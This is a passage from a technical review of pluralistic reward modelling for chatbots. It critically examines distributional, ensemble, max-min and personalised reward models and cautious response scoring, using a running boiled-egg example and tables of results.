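Their training loss is the sum of two parts. The first is the soft-label loss for comparisons, with the mean-and-variance formula in place of the logistic function. The second, which has a weight of 0.1, classes each response as below both thresholds, between them or above both, and penalises the model for giving the right class a low probability. In simulations with threshold labels drawn from known bell curves, the method recovered both the true means and standard deviations, while a model trained on comparisons alone did not.

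#### Results on real preferences

Existing datasets have no threshold labels, so Fang and colleagues generated them with other models. One set came from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B, a point-estimate reward model. For two others, the language models DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash rated each response on six qualities, and the researchers combined the ratings using fixed weights. They placed the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores.

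The table shows the accuracy of reward models trained on MultiPref and built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, next to the accuracy of the models that supplied the labels.

| Reward model | RewardBench | PPE-P | Supplier's own RewardBench | Supplier's own PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, vote shares | 72.6% | 60.4% | – | – |
| Mean and variance, no anchors | 78.3% | 60.9% | – | – |
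| Anchors from Skywork | 82.9% | 61.3% | 93.1% | 66.5% |
| Anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 60.5% | 86.1% | 59.3% |
| Anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83.1% | 61.0% | 81.7% | 57.6% |

Anchors raised accuracy by 8 to 10 points on RewardBench but by less than one point on PPE-P, which consists of users' votes. In the 3-billion-parameter models, anchors added 7 to 10 points on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on PPE-P after training on MultiPref. Bradley-Terry reached 59.3% on PPE-P, compared with 58.2% for the version with DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors and 56.3% for another anchored version.

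Anchors also weakened the correlation between the predicted means and standard deviations. This makes the two outputs less redundant, but it doesn't by itself show that the standard deviation measures disagreement. Fang and colleagues did not test whether the standard deviation identifies the pairs on which annotators disagreed, although MultiPref contains the votes needed for that test.

#### Where the gains come from

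The anchored models learned from stronger models as well as from annotators, which could explain much of their advantage. The gains were largest where the models supplying the anchors were much more accurate than the Bradley-Terry model. On PPE-P, both DeepSeek judges were less accurate than the 8-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model, and their anchors hardly helped. After training on HelpSteer2, a Bradley-Terry model of the same size already reached 87.1% on RewardBench, so it had nothing to learn from the DeepSeek judges on that test. Anchored versions scored between 87.6% and 88.8%, and the mean-and-variance model without anchors scored 88.2%.

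Copying can't be the whole explanation. The model with DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors outscored DeepSeek-V4-Flash itself on both tests, so it must have combined the labels with what it learned from human votes. Part of the RewardBench gain on MultiPref also appeared without any anchors. The missing experiment is to train a point-estimate reward model on the same threshold labels. If that model gained just as much, the predicted variance would explain little of the improvement.

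A deeper problem is that the mathematics requires the proportion of people who think a response clears each threshold, but each label comes from a single score by a single model. If DeepSeek always places complete, accurate answers in the top class, the threshold loss trains the reward model to be certain that the long egg answer is excellent, whatever the cooks at the stove think. The comparison loss counteracts this because it includes the cooks' votes, but the threshold labels still push the predicted spread towards representing uncertainty about DeepSeek's verdict rather than disagreement among people. The labels also carry over DeepSeek's priorities through the fixed weights, which give completeness 20% and conciseness 10%.

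Human labels would fit the theory better. HelpSteer2 already has several individual ratings per response, so researchers could set thresholds of "at least 2" and "at least 4" and keep the proportion of annotators whose ratings met each threshold. They could then check whether the resulting standard deviations identify divisive pairs better than a detector with an AUROC of 0.6.

### How well the diffusion model matches repeated ratings

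Wang and colleagues compared their model's samples directly with individual ratings of helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2, which range from 0 to 4. They used the version of their model trained on 569,000 examples rated on up to 19 attributes.

One measure is the Wasserstein distance, the average number of points the predicted ratings would have to move to match the human ones. Another, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, compares the probabilities of the ratings but ignores how far apart the ratings are. Lower is better for both. The first two baselines ignore the response and always predict the same distribution.

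| Prediction | Helpfulness, Wasserstein | Helpfulness, Jensen-Shannon | Correctness, Wasserstein | Correctness, Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | 0.804 | 0.215 | 0.846 | 0.251 |
| Overall distribution of ratings | 1.030 | 0.231 | 1.019 | 0.224 |
| One bell curve for all responses | 1.032 | 0.254 | 1.024 | 0.252 |
| A single rating | 1.032 | 0.254 | 0.995 | 0.415 |

For helpfulness, the diffusion model came closest on both measures and on a third. For correctness, it came closest only on Wasserstein distance. The overall distribution of ratings, which is the same for every response, was closer on the other two.

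Part of the 0.8 distance on a five-point scale is unavoidable because each response has only three to five ratings. Suppose 60% of all annotators would give an answer 4 and the rest would give it 0. Even a perfect prediction of that split would differ from the ratings of a random panel of five by 0.66 points on average.

The baselines are the weaker part of this test. Wang and colleagues argue for diffusion on the grounds that a bell curve can't capture divided opinion, but the only bell curve they compare it with is the same for every response. A model that predicts a separate mean and variance for each response might do as well as diffusion, and so might the five-class model that Zhang and colleagues trained on the same ratings.

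#### Several peaks

The researchers also counted how often the model's samples for a response fell into separate regions of the scale. This happened for 37.6% of responses whose helpfulness ratings differed by at most one point, 55.5% of those whose ratings differed by at least two points, and 63.2% of those that one annotator rated low and another rated high. The results for correctness were almost the same.

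The model predicted several peaks more often when annotators disagreed more, but it also did so for more than a third of the responses on which they nearly agreed. The presence of several peaks predicts whether ratings are at least two points apart with an AUROC of 0.59. This tests single responses rather than pairs, so it isn't strictly comparable with Zhang and colleagues' figures, but the signal seems about as weak.

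Some of those peaks may come from the sampling procedure. At each step, the network predicts the noise once with the response and once without it, and the default setting multiplies the difference between the two predictions by seven. Only a multiplier of one would follow the distribution the network learned, but using one lowered the score on RewardBench 2 from 65.6 to 57.6. Taking 100 denoising steps instead of ten lowered the score to 49.4, though finer steps ought to approximate the intended distribution better. Wang and colleagues chose the settings that rank responses best, which may not be the most accurate for describing people's opinions.

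A second version of the model learns from comparisons alone, without ratings, so Wang and colleagues assign an artificial reward of 0.5 to every preferred response and −0.5 to every rejected one. A response that wins 60% of its comparisons therefore has targets at both values, whether the votes came from firm camps or from people who chose at random. Two peaks in the predicted distribution don't necessarily mean that people were divided into camps.

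The human ratings are also weaker evidence that people form separate camps than they seem. Wang and colleagues report that the helpfulness ratings form separated clusters for 28% of responses, and they take this as evidence that opinion has several peaks. But chance could produce as many clusters even if opinion had only one peak. Suppose 40% of people would rate an answer 2, 20% each would rate it 1 and 3, and 10% each would rate it 0 and 4. Four random annotators would still leave an unused rating between two used ones 39% of the time. We would need many more ratings per response to show that a reward model has learned where people form camps. Jiang and colleagues came closer to the number required by collecting 25 votes per pair.

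## Learning several reward functions instead of one

The example of strict and generous annotators showed that separate reward distributions don't record whether the people who like one response dislike the other. The table shows two ways five people could rate the egg answers. In the first population, the three beginners love the long answer and the two cooks at the stove love the short one. In the second, four of the five rate both answers the same.

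| Person | First population: long / short | Second population: long / short |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 / 1 | 5 / 1 |
| B | 5 / 1 | 5 / 5 |
| C | 5 / 1 | 5 / 5 |
| D | 1 / 5 | 1 / 1 |
| E | 1 / 5 | 1 / 1 |

In both populations, the long answer gets three 5s and two 1s, and the short answer gets two 5s and three 1s. A perfect distributional reward model would make the same predictions for both populations, even though two people firmly prefer the short answer in the first and nobody does in the second.

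Developers can learn several reward functions, each scoring all responses from a single point of view. This keeps each person's ratings together. For the first population, one function with weight 0.6 would score the long answer higher, and another with weight 0.4 would score the short answer higher.

### Pairwise calibration

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose a standard for such a set of functions. The weights add up to 1, and the set's predicted share for a response is the total weight of the functions that score it above its rival. The set is pairwise calibrated if the predicted share equals the vote share for every pair. Its calibration error is the average of

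(predicted share − vote share)²

over pairs of responses sampled from the starting model.

Two reward functions can match votes that no single set of scores can. In the three-candidate egg example, one function can have the beginners' ranking (long, medium, short) and a weight of 0.6, and the other the cooks' ranking (medium, short, long) and a weight of 0.4. Together they predict that the long answer gets 60% of the votes against each rival and that the medium answer gets 100% against the short one. These predictions match the votes exactly, whereas the best Bradley-Terry scores missed each figure by about 18 percentage points.

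Only the order of the scores counts here. Halpern and colleagues plan to train a separate policy on each function, and when β is small, each policy will nearly always give whichever response its function scores higher. Picking one of the two policies at random according to the weights would therefore produce the long egg answer about 60% of the time if long and short were the only options. (Whether developers should pick at random is a separate question.)

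The training data need several votes per pair but no record of who cast them. Searching for all the functions and weights at once would be too expensive, so Halpern and colleagues add one function at a time:

1. They train the first reward model on the vote shares. On the egg pair it scores the long answer higher, so a set containing only this model predicts 100% for the long answer, which is 40 points too high.
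2. They train the next model on the errors that remain, which pushes it to favour the short answer.
3. They adjust all the weights to fit the votes as well as possible, here to 0.6 and 0.4, and return to step 2.

#### How many functions are enough

Learning one reward function per annotator would match the votes perfectly but require training far too many functions. Halpern and colleagues prove that a smaller set can come close, by treating annotators like a poll sample. Suppose we pick k annotators at random, turn each one's preferences into a reward function and weight the functions equally. On a pair with vote share p, the expected squared error is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). At least one set must do as well as the average set, so 1/(4ε) functions, rounded up, are enough to achieve an error of at most ε.

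| Functions | Guaranteed squared error | Typical error in the predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.125 | 35 points |
| 6 | 0.042 | 20 points |
| 25 | 0.01 | 10 points |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 5 points |

With six functions, the guarantee still allows a 60–40 vote to come out as 80–20. This bound covers even the most complicated patterns of opinion, so real sets may do much better, as the egg example shows. The proof also doesn't give developers a way to find a good set. Halpern and colleagues show that finding a perfect one is NP-hard, even for a single prompt with exactly known vote shares, so there is probably no efficient method that always works.

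A calibrated set could still include a function that favours responses almost everybody rejects. The paper proves that developers can remove such outliers with a limited loss of calibration, but the result does not help when people are very divided. To count as an outlier, a function must disagree with more than twice as many votes as the best possible function. On MultiPref, the majority's choice gets 63% of the votes on average, so even the best function disagrees with 37%, and an outlier would have to disagree with more than 74%. A function that always ranked the minority's choice higher would disagree with only 63%, so it would not count as an outlier.

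#### Results on four datasets

Halpern and colleagues trained eight reward models on each of four datasets, starting from Llama-3-8B. As a benchmark, they calculated the error of an ideal single function that picks the majority's choice on every held-out pair. Sets of two to four functions had lower error than this benchmark on all four datasets, and the gains tapered off at around six functions.

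Two reward functions can beat this benchmark without carrying any information about what people prefer. If they have equal weights and contradict each other on every pair, they predict a 50–50 vote everywhere. When the majority's share on a pair is m, their squared error is (m − 0.5)² and the ideal single function's is (1 − m)². The first error minus the second is m − 0.75, so the two functions do better whenever the average majority share is below 75%.

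| Dataset | Pairs | Average majority share | Error of two contradictory functions, compared with the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 63% | 0.12 lower |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 74% | 0.01 lower |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 76% | 0.01 higher |
| Reddit summaries | 3,217 | 84% | 0.09 higher |

The results on PersonalLLM and the Reddit summaries are therefore more convincing, although PersonalLLM's votes come from reward models rather than people. A harder test would compare the set of reward functions with a Bradley-Terry model trained on vote shares. Even if that model predicted the votes equally well, the set would have an advantage in policy training, because a policy trained on a single score would usually still be one-sided.

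To check that the functions differed, the researchers used each one to rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts. The rankings differed most on the three larger datasets. In hand-picked examples, the top-ranked responses varied in tone, emphasis and length but didn't take opposing positions. When the prompt asked whether the Bible is based on facts, all five functions shown ranked a cautious, neutral answer first. One reason may be that all the candidates came from the same starting model, which limits how much the top-ranked responses can differ.

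#### What the votes leave open

Without annotator identities, many sets of functions fit the same votes. Suppose the five people also vote three to two for a long answer about cooking rice. The same three beginners may have chosen the long answer both times, or only one of them may have. The vote shares are the same in both cases, so a calibrated set of functions could link the two preferences correctly or wrongly. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives a similar example with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups still correctly predicts that 50% choose A overall.

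Matching how people split on every pair doesn't determine their first choices either. If half the population ranks the egg answers long, medium, short and the other half in reverse, people split 50–50 on every pair. The same happens if all six possible rankings are equally common. Nobody ranks the medium answer top in the first case, but a third of people do in the second.

Halpern and colleagues accept these limits and aim only to match the votes, not to recover real groups. They also avoid fixed groups because people with the same recorded traits often disagree and one person's preferences change with context. For example, a beginner who wants the long egg answer on Sunday afternoon may want just the number on Monday morning.

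### Training for the worst-off group

If developers know which votes came from the same person, they can group annotators who vote alike. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) starts with a chosen number of reward models, one per group. It assigns each annotator to the model that best predicts their votes, retrains each model on the votes of the people assigned to it, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The annotators don't have to state their age, country or anything else about themselves.

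The second stage trains a single policy for all the groups. At each step, the algorithm finds the group whose reward model gives the policy's responses the lowest average score, then updates the policy to raise that score. The goal is to maximize the lowest group average, subject to the usual KL penalty.

Chakraborty and colleagues simulated all the disagreement in their experiments. In the first, 80% of the annotators preferred film reviews that a classifier rated as positive, and 20% preferred shorter reviews. GPT-2 trained on one reward model wrote positive reviews but didn't keep them short, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This conflict was easier to resolve than the one between the beginners and the cooks, because the majority didn't care about length and the minority didn't care about sentiment.

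In the larger experiments, GPT-4 simulated annotators with different preferences, and the algorithm sorted all of them into the correct two groups by its fourth round. The researchers also trained single reward models on different mixtures of the two groups. When the groups were equal in size, the single model correctly predicted 70% of the second group's choices. Its accuracy on those choices fell to 49% when the first group was twice as large, and to 42% when it was ten times as large.

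They then trained policies based on Tulu2-7B, an open language model, and had GPT-4 compare the policies' responses with those of the original model. The table gives win rates for the first and second groups.

| Dataset | MaxMin-RLHF | One reward model, equal groups | One reward model, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
| P2 | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
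| P3 | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

The last column has the largest differences, but the paper describes sorting annotators only for two groups of equal size. The middle column is therefore the fairer comparison, where the second group's advantage is 2 to 8 points. With 50 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. The experiments don't show whether the algorithm would find a group that made up only a tenth of the annotators.

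*MPO* (2025), which proposes a cheaper way to combine preferences, criticises MaxMin-RLHF for unstable training and for the cost of several reward models.

#### Whether small groups get a veto

The size of a group has no effect on the max-min objective. Suppose the beginners get a reward of 1 from the long egg answer and 0 from the short one, and the cooks get the reverse. If the policy gives the long answer with probability q, the beginners get q on average and the cooks get 1 − q. The lower of the two is highest when q is 0.5, even if the cooks are only 1% of users. If a medium answer gives both groups 0.6, the best policy always gives that answer.

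The kind of compromise that is reasonable for eggs can be alarming on other topics. Suppose 1% of users get a reward of 1 when the chatbot insults a religious minority and 0 otherwise, while everybody else has the opposite preference. The max-min policy would insult the minority in half of its answers. Even if the insulted group valued an insult at −10, the policy would insult them in one answer out of twelve. A group loses its influence once another group is worse off, so this isn't quite a veto. But a group that almost nothing satisfies can stay worst off throughout training, which then optimizes the policy for that group alone.

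The 1% have this power only if the algorithm puts them in their own group. With two groups, it would probably put them in a larger one, where their votes would barely count. The number of groups the developers choose can therefore determine whose preferences matter, even though the algorithm assigns people to the groups.

The votes also can't show which group is worst off, because they don't fix the zero point of a group's scores. Adding ten to all of the cooks' scores would fit the votes equally well, but it would make the cooks look so well off that the policy would serve only the beginners. Developers need a way to put the groups' scores on a common scale before comparing them.

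### Inferring a user's preferences from a few choices

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) replaces groups with a vector, a short list of numbers that summarises one user's preferences. In this method, called variational preference learning (VPL), a network called the encoder reads a few of the user's earlier comparisons and outputs a bell-curve distribution over plausible vectors. A second network scores each response using the prompt and a vector drawn from that distribution. The difference between two responses' scores then goes into the Bradley-Terry formula as usual.

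The two networks are trained to predict the user's other votes, with a penalty if the encoder's bell curve is far from a standard one. If a new user picks the short answer to two questions about cooking, the encoder should place them near other people who like short answers, and the short egg answer should score higher. The researchers compare this to asking each new user two to eight survey questions.

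Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on simulated users. In one dataset, two users rank pets and disagree about the middle of the ranking. In the others, each user always prefers the response with the higher GPT-4 rating for one quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. The distributional model in the table is the kind Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed.

| Simulated users | Language model | Bradley-Terry | Distributional model | VPL |
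|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pet owners, conflicting pairs only | GPT-2 | 63.3% | 70.6% | 100% |
| Two users, one quality each | GPT-2 | 49.8% | 49.6% | 74.8% |
| Two users, one quality each | Llama 2 7B | 47.2% | 49.5% | 76.4% |
| Four users, one quality each | GPT-2 | 53.5% | 52.9% | 61.5% |

The other methods score near 50% in the two-user rows because the test keeps only pairs on which the two users disagree, so a single score always matches one user's choice and contradicts the other's. VPL's 75% shows that a few choices can be enough to tell which of two sharply different users is asking. Its accuracy fell to 61.5% with four types of user, and real users are more varied than that.

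The team also found that the learned scores varied widely in scale between users, which makes it hard to train one policy for everybody. Their best fix was to replace each score with the average probability that the user prefers the response to others in the data. This amounts to a Borda count for a single user. It puts every user's scores on a scale from 0 to 1, which would also help with comparing groups, but it discards information about how strongly people feel.

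*Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) builds on VPL by reducing the vector's influence on the score when the user's preferences are unclear from their choices.

*PAL* (2024) also needs comparisons labelled by user, but it describes each user as a mixture. The algorithm learns a small number of prototypes, which are typical sets of preferences. The prototypes are the same for all users, but each user has their own weights, which add up to 1. The weighted average of the prototypes is the user's ideal point, and responses closer to that point score higher. If one prototype is a preference for full explanations and another is a preference for only the answer, the cooks at the stove might have weights of 0.1 and 0.9. In a second version, the ideal point also depends on the prompt, so the same cook could want short answers about eggs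 and detailed ones about tax.

### How much each person must contribute

With two prototypes, PAL has to learn only one new number for each user, because the two weights sum to one. But people's votes are noisy, so estimating even one number takes several votes. In the small retest described earlier, people repeated 68% of their choices, as we would expect if each vote matched the person's lasting preference 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). At that level of noise, we would put a person in the right group 80% of the time after one vote on a pair that beginners and cooks disagree about, 90% of the time after three such votes, and 98% after nine. If the two groups disagree on only one pair in five, collecting nine such votes takes about 45 randomly chosen comparisons.

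Choosing the questions well reduces this burden. In simulated robot tasks, Poddar and colleagues picked the comparisons that would reveal the most about the user, and the policy performed as well with half as many questions.

*Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) tested ensembles on data from real annotators who had labelled different numbers of items. The items were texts such as abusive messages, not chatbot responses. Training one member of the ensemble per annotator worked well when each person had labelled many items. It worked less well on a dataset with 670 annotators, many of whom had labelled few items, and on one with only three annotators. On those datasets, drawing labels at random from the whole pool worked better, but this method doesn't model individual annotators.

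A common compromise is to estimate each person's preferences separately and then pull the estimates towards the average, most strongly for people with little data. *PEBS* (2026) applies this to the way raters use a 0–100 scale, since one person's 70 may be another's 50. With this approach, the estimate for a newcomer with unusual tastes stays too close to the average until they have provided enough data.

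Finer groups have the same shortage of data. Wu and Bodhwani point out that an estimate for one combination of age, gender and religion may be based on far fewer respondents than an estimate for gender alone.

### Predictions for people who disagree with the rest

The broadest test on real annotators is *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* by Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026). They used 46 datasets, covering judgements such as politeness, sentiment and hate speech, to test 15 algorithms that predict how a particular person will rate a text. The algorithms ranged from simple averages to neural networks with a separate output for each annotator.

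For each annotator, the researchers calculated how often other people rated the same texts differently and what share of the texts the annotator had left unrated. They checked whether either figure was associated with larger prediction errors, comparing annotators only within the same dataset and algorithm. The more an annotator disagreed with others, the less accurately the algorithms predicted that annotator's ratings. The share of texts left unrated made no statistically significant difference.

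This result is worrying for methods meant to represent minorities, but it has two possible explanations. The algorithms may be making predictions too close to the average for people with unusual views. Or some of the people who disagree most may be careless, and no algorithm can predict random clicks. More data per person would distinguish these explanations, because someone with firm but unusual views should become easier to predict as they rate more texts, while a careless annotator should not. The regression that Lowmanstone and colleagues used estimates the effects of disagreement and amount of data separately, so it can't show whether more data improves predictions for the people who disagree most.

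They also suggest that people who share little data need not expect worse predictions. A non-significant result is too weak to support that claim, especially since people who rated few texts also provided few ratings to test against and counted for less in the analysis. The result also does not conflict with the problems sparse data caused in *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision*, because that paper compared whole datasets rather than people within one dataset.

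Reward models for chatbots may behave differently from these text-rating algorithms, but average accuracy would hide the same problem. If a personalised reward model predicts 80% of choices correctly for nine out of ten users and 50% for the tenth, its average accuracy is 77%. Developers can check for this by reporting accuracy separately for the annotators who most often disagree with the rest.

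## What to do with a comparison known to be divisive

Suppose developers have retested their annotators and are confident that the beginners firmly want the long answer to the egg question, while the cooks at the stove firmly want the short one. The developers can change what the reward model learns from the pair, how they choose among responses, or what the chatbot says to the user.

### Dropping the pair or calling it a tie

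The simplest option is to leave the pair out of training. Zhang and colleagues suggest this as one use for a reward model that detects divisive pairs. The votes on the egg question then no longer affect the gap between its two answers' scores. The reward model still scores both answers, so the other training pairs determine the gap.

Dropping the divided pairs can backfire. In the earlier example of 100 pairs, a reward model that scored responses only by length learned a gap of 2.44 when trained on every vote. The 20 divided pairs contained the only votes against the longer response, so without them no finite gap minimizes the loss, and the model becomes more certain about the long egg answer.

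Some filters change labels as well as removing pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a filter that keeps a pair when two reward models agree with its label and flips the label when both disagree with it. People agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the flipped ones, so the filter evidently corrects many mistakes. But we can't tell from the 92% how many of the flipped labels were mistakes and how many were minority preferences. Suppose a cook at the stove was the only person who judged the egg pair, and both reward models favour long answers. The filter would flip the cook's label, and most people who checked the result would approve, because most people prefer the long answer.

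Ghafouri and colleagues describe a gentler method, which weights the loss on each vote. Annotators who often contradict themselves get a low weight, while a cook who chooses the short answer every time keeps full weight. This reduces noise while preserving both groups' influence, but the reward model still has to fit both groups with one score gap.

Developers can also relabel the pair as a tie. Zhang and colleagues say that an ideal judge would call a tie when people are likely to disagree. The best policy then keeps the starting model's odds between the two answers, so if that model gave the long answer nine times as often as the short one, the trained policy will too. Labeling the pair a tie also marks the choice as unimportant, although it matters to all five annotators.

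### Removing divisive prompts from tests

Dropping comparisons makes more sense in a benchmark, where the aim is to measure a model rather than train it. Zhang and colleagues propose dropping the 50 WildBench prompts that their five-class reward model ranked as most divisive. Of these prompts, 42% involved disputes over refusal, in which the judge always preferred the complying response, and 16% were underspecified tasks.

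A developer whose policy is to refuse such requests therefore loses points for following it. Zhang and colleagues recommend that general benchmarks include only prompts on which people largely agree. Someone still has to read the flagged prompts before removing them, since at least 21 of the 50 belonged to neither class. The filtered benchmark also doesn't measure how a chatbot handles disputed requests, so developers need a separate test that scores responses against their stated policy.

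A filter for unstable judgements can leave divisive comparisons in the data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tests its models only on comparisons in which the participant called one response "much better", because people repeated those choices more often. The beginners would call one egg answer "much better" and the cooks would say the same of the other, so the pair would pass this filter.

### Scoring responses cautiously

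With a distributional reward model, developers can mark down responses that have a wide predicted spread:

cautious score = mean − λ × standard deviation

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose again that the beginners rate the long egg answer 5 and the short one 1, and the cooks do the reverse. The long answer has a mean of 3.4, the short one has a mean of 2.6, and both have a standard deviation of 1.96. Now add a compromise answer that all five people rate 3. With no penalty the long answer wins, but once λ exceeds about 0.2 the compromise does.

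If the compromise is not among the candidates, the penalty doesn't change the ranking. The long and short answers have the same spread, so the long one stays 0.8 ahead at any λ. The penalty helps the cooks only if the candidates include an answer they dislike less.

A stricter version scores each response by a low quantile of its predicted rewards, such as the 1st percentile. By that measure, the long and short answers each score 1 and the compromise scores 3.

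#### Harmful responses

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested low-quantile scoring on the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF. They collected jailbreak prompts, which are worded to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and paired a harmful response with a safe one for each prompt. They counted how often each reward model scored the harmful response higher, and measured each model's accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons.

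| Reward model and training data | Harmful response scored higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, both, scored by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, both, scored by 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, both, scored by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
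| Categorical, both, scored by 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The best cautious model chose the harmful response 13.4% of the time, compared with 25.1% for the ordinary model trained on the same data. Its helpfulness accuracy was two points lower, but the categorical model scored by its mean had the same lower accuracy, so caution did not cause the drop.

The method works because a harmful answer to a jailbreak prompt is often helpful in a narrow sense, so one group of annotators would reward it and the other would reject it. Its scores therefore have a wide spread and a low 1% quantile. But these annotators disagreed because they had different instructions, and there was a good reason to side with those who objected. Using a low quantile always favors the people who object, even in cases like the egg example, where neither group's objection deserves priority. The test also used prepared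 pairs of responses, so it doesn't show how a policy trained on the cautious scores would behave.

#### Picking from several samples

Fang and colleagues used quantiles to choose the best of several responses to each of 500 prompts. In their model, the 10% quantile is the mean minus 1.28 standard deviations. Lower quantiles led to better choices, as scored by UltraRM-13b.

UltraRM-13b gives each response a single score, so this result can't show that caution served more people. If UltraRM scored the long egg answer above the compromise, choosing the compromise would count as a loss even if the cooks were happier with it. The experiment does suggest that the penalty steers selection away from responses that the smaller reward model overrated.

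Wang and colleagues applied the formula above, which they call a lower confidence bound, to their diffusion model with λ set to 0.4. It beat the plain mean in all nine tests, but by only 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points. For instance, with 32 candidates on a set of tasks that have correct answers, the score rose from 57.64% to 57.80%. Gains this small have little practical value, and on tasks like these they reflect accuracy rather than how many people a response pleases.

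The diffusion model's accuracy improved more when it could abstain. Wang and colleagues set aside the 30% of cases in which its samples for the two leading responses overlapped most. On one set of helpfulness comparisons, accuracy on the rest rose from 80.8% to 88.1%. A developer could send the other 30% to human annotators. A point-estimate reward model could also abstain when its scores for the two responses are close, but Wang and colleagues didn't compare the two methods.

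#### DARC

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, also choose among responses that a finished language model has already written. They score each one with

cautious value = −(1 ÷ c) × log(average of e^(−c × rating))

where c sets the degree of caution. The exponential gives low ratings extra weight. The compromise egg answer has a value of 3 at any c, because everybody rates it 3. The long answer has a value of 3.20 when c is 0.1 and 1.89 when c is 1, so the choice switches to the compromise as c grows. Their most successful variant keeps every response whose value is close to the best, then picks the one with the smallest spread.

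The method needs several ratings per response, which developers rarely have. As a substitute, Zou and colleagues reword each response slightly and measure how much a reward model's score changes. The size of the change had a rank correlation of 0.65 with human disagreement, which fell to 0.41 after they controlled for length and average reward. Of the 100 prompts that divided people most, 64 were also among the 100 with the least stable scores, compared with 20 expected by chance.

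In the main test, one group of people supplied the ratings that guided the choice of response, and a different group judged the result. The baseline picks the response with the highest estimated average. The last two rows use a language model first trained with rDPO, a version of DPO designed for noisy labels.

| Prompts and method | Average rating | Spread among raters | Average on the worst tenth of prompts |
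|---|---|---|---|
| All, baseline | 7.56 | 0.67 | 6.73 |
| All, DARC | 8.08 | 0.55 | 7.62 |
| Most divided fifth, baseline | 7.62 | 1.00 | 6.10 |
| Most divided fifth, DARC | 8.34 | 0.65 | 7.60 |
| All, rDPO with baseline | 8.17 | 0.69 | 7.20 |
| All, rDPO with DARC | 8.15 | 0.58 | 7.60 |

This is the best evidence for caution because people judged the results. In the most divided fifth, the average rating rose and the spread shrank, so the least satisfied raters probably became more satisfied.

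The rise in the average is odd, though, because no other rule could have beaten the baseline on that measure if the baseline had used the true averages. Part of DARC's advantage must therefore come from correcting poor estimates, not from finding compromises. The rDPO rows look more like the expected effect of caution, with a smaller spread and almost no change in the average.

The last column describes bad prompts rather than dissatisfied people. The same two cooks could dislike the chosen response every time without putting any prompt in the worst tenth. Zou and colleagues would have to follow individual raters across prompts to find out whether the same people repeatedly dislike the chosen response.

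In a separate breakdown, DARC's gain grew from 0.13 points on the least divided fifth of prompts to 1.04 on the most divided. Some of that growth is probably a selection effect, because the prompts were ranked by disagreement over the baseline's own response. The most divided group therefore contains the prompts where the baseline had chosen a contentious response and almost any alternative would have divided people less.

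### Three kinds of pluralism

Cautious scoring looks for one response that few people dislike. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, instead define three ways in which one model can reflect a range of views:

- **Overton pluralism:** the model gives the whole range of reasonable answers, either as a set or combined in one response. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society finds acceptable.
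- **Steerable pluralism:** the model faithfully adopts a particular perspective when someone specifies it.
- **Distributional pluralism:** the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

Wu and Bodhwani illustrate these three kinds of model with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton-pluralistic model sets out the cases for expanding them, expanding them with exemptions, and keeping things as they are. A steerable model told to put people with limited mobility first bases its answer on that priority. If residents split 50–30–20 over the three options, a distributional model gives the three answers in those proportions.

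#### Presenting several views

An Overton-style answer about boiling eggs could open with the two boiling times and put everything else below, so the cooks can stop after the first line and the beginners can read on. This works because the two groups want different amounts of the same content. It can't settle a dispute over whether to refuse, because a response can't both give instructions and withhold them.

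Developers can build such responses from several models. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier system, Modular Pluralism, in which models for different communities each contribute a perspective and another model summarises them. The paper's own method trains a single small model to present several views directly. Ordinary training may already help a little. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites the argument that longer chatbot responses typically include a few perspectives.

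Wu and Bodhwani propose two measures for judging a response, because counting its views isn't enough. Coverage is the share of the views people actually hold that the response includes, and validity is the share of the response's views that people actually hold. If residents hold four positions and a response presents five, three of which match, coverage is 75% and validity is 60%. Without the validity measure, a model could score well by inventing opinions. Of the 29 studies that met their criteria for a stated goal and a real human population, only four aimed at Overton pluralism.

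#### Asking or adapting

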